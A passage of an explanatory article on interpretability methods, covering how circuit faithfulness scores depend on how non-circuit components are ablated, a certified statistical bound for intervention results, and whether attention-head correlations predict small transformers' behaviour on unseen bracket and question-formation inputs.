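Suppose that, on prompts with plural subjects, a circuit raises the logit of "are" by 2 relative to "is". On these prompts, the rest of the network always adds another 1, perhaps because the model is biased towards "are" in sentences of this form. The full network's margin is therefore 3. On ordinary text, the rest of the network adds only 0.4 on average.

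| How researchers remove the rest | Remaining margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 2 | 67% |
| Set it to its average on the task's prompts | 3 | 100% |
| Set it to its average on ordinary text | 2.4 | 80% |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Setting the rest of the network to zero requires the circuit to produce the whole margin by itself, whereas setting it to its average on the task requires the circuit to produce only what varies between prompts.

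In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that faithfulness scores for real circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers removed the components outside the circuit. They concluded that a score partly reflects the researcher's choices, because the method of removal helps determine what task the circuit has to perform.

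Later results are consistent with this, including the differences Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between noising and denoising. Asiaee also reports that fidelity results can change with the distribution of interventions.

### A guarantee for the average

Researchers often run a few thousand interventions, look at the results as they come in, and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee's July 2026 proposal, Certified Interventional Fidelity, addresses this problem.

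The researcher first states a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average score is no further from the measured average than

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

A margin of 0.02 requires 4,612 tests. Asiaee spreads the 5% risk of error over all possible stopping points so that researchers can stop whenever they like. The simplest version of this method gives a margin of about 0.048 after the same 4,612 tests. A more elaborate version takes advantage of scores that vary little and reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

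The method also lets researchers test suspected failures more often without distorting the average. Suppose that one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the stated distribution but 55% of the tests. Each of these tests then gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.45, or 2. The weighted average still estimates the average over the stated distribution.

In tests on digit-recognition networks and on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, the method showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. But the guarantee covers only the stated distributions, so a certificate for prompts in which 80% of the nouns match would not apply to prompts in which 50% do.

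The choice of score can also hide effects in the wrong direction. For activation patching, Asiaee suggests measuring how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs a patch closes, and counting any negative result as 0. Suppose a patch closes the whole gap on half of the prompts, and on the other half moves the output in the wrong direction by twice the gap. Its average effect is −0.5, but its average score is 0.5, and the method could certify that score very precisely. A researcher who suspects opposite effects should choose a bounded score that keeps the sign of the effect.

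### Can correlations predict behaviour on new inputs?

Predicting how a network will behave on new inputs may not require finding causes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge an interpretation by whether it predicts this behaviour, even if the patterns it relies on don't cause it.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. The string "(())" meets both rules, "(()(" meets neither, and ")(" meets only the counting rule. The training data contained no strings that met only the counting rule. All the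 models classified strings like those in the training data almost perfectly, but their classifications of strings like ")(" differed.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention on familiar strings only. In some models, a head's attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

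In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same answers as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which models would move that auxiliary in new sentences, with 76% precision and 85% recall.

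### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket heads produced the nesting behaviour by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that consistently attended to the violations in the new strings followed the nesting rule less after this change. Models with a second type of head, which attends to different tokens depending on how the string ends, followed it more. The second type therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though these heads worked against it. Li and colleagues found the same effects when they changed one head at a time or gave each head its average attention pattern. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

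These findings are compatible because the prediction comes from comparing different models, while the intervention changes a single model. Training that leads to the nesting rule may also tend to produce these heads, perhaps as a side effect, in which case the heads would predict the rule without causing it.

Li and colleagues defend correlational evidence by pointing to genetics, where correlations between inherited traits are useful and experiments can mislead. Editing a cell's genes can activate a gene that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unintentionally select cells in which that gene is defective. Edits to a network can have side effects too, which is a reason to check interventions carefully but doesn't make a correlation causal.

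The correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. When Li and colleagues tested predictions on randomly chosen models, the presence of a bracket head had an AUROC of 0.85, while training settings alone, such as the number of layers, had an AUROC of 0.95. When the test models all shared a combination of settings that none of the other models had, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings, close to guessing, and to 0.73 for the heads. So the heads provide information that the settings don't, but some of their apparent success came from differences between settings.

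The experiment exposes a serious weakness in causal tests on familiar inputs. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, 18 judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A cause can therefore be inactive on every prompt tested and still control the answer on a new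 one. The remedy is to intervene on new inputs as well, which is how Li and colleagues discovered that the attention patterns mattered.

Their method needs many comparable models whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, and developers of large language models rarely have hundreds to compare. Li and colleagues say their result shows that a split between prediction and causation can occur, not that it generally does. They also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which causal features predicted a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal ones did.

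Whether a correlation is enough depends on how it will be used. A developer choosing among the bracket models could use either type of head to find those likely to follow the nesting rule. But strengthening the second type to encourage that rule would probably make a model less likely to follow it.
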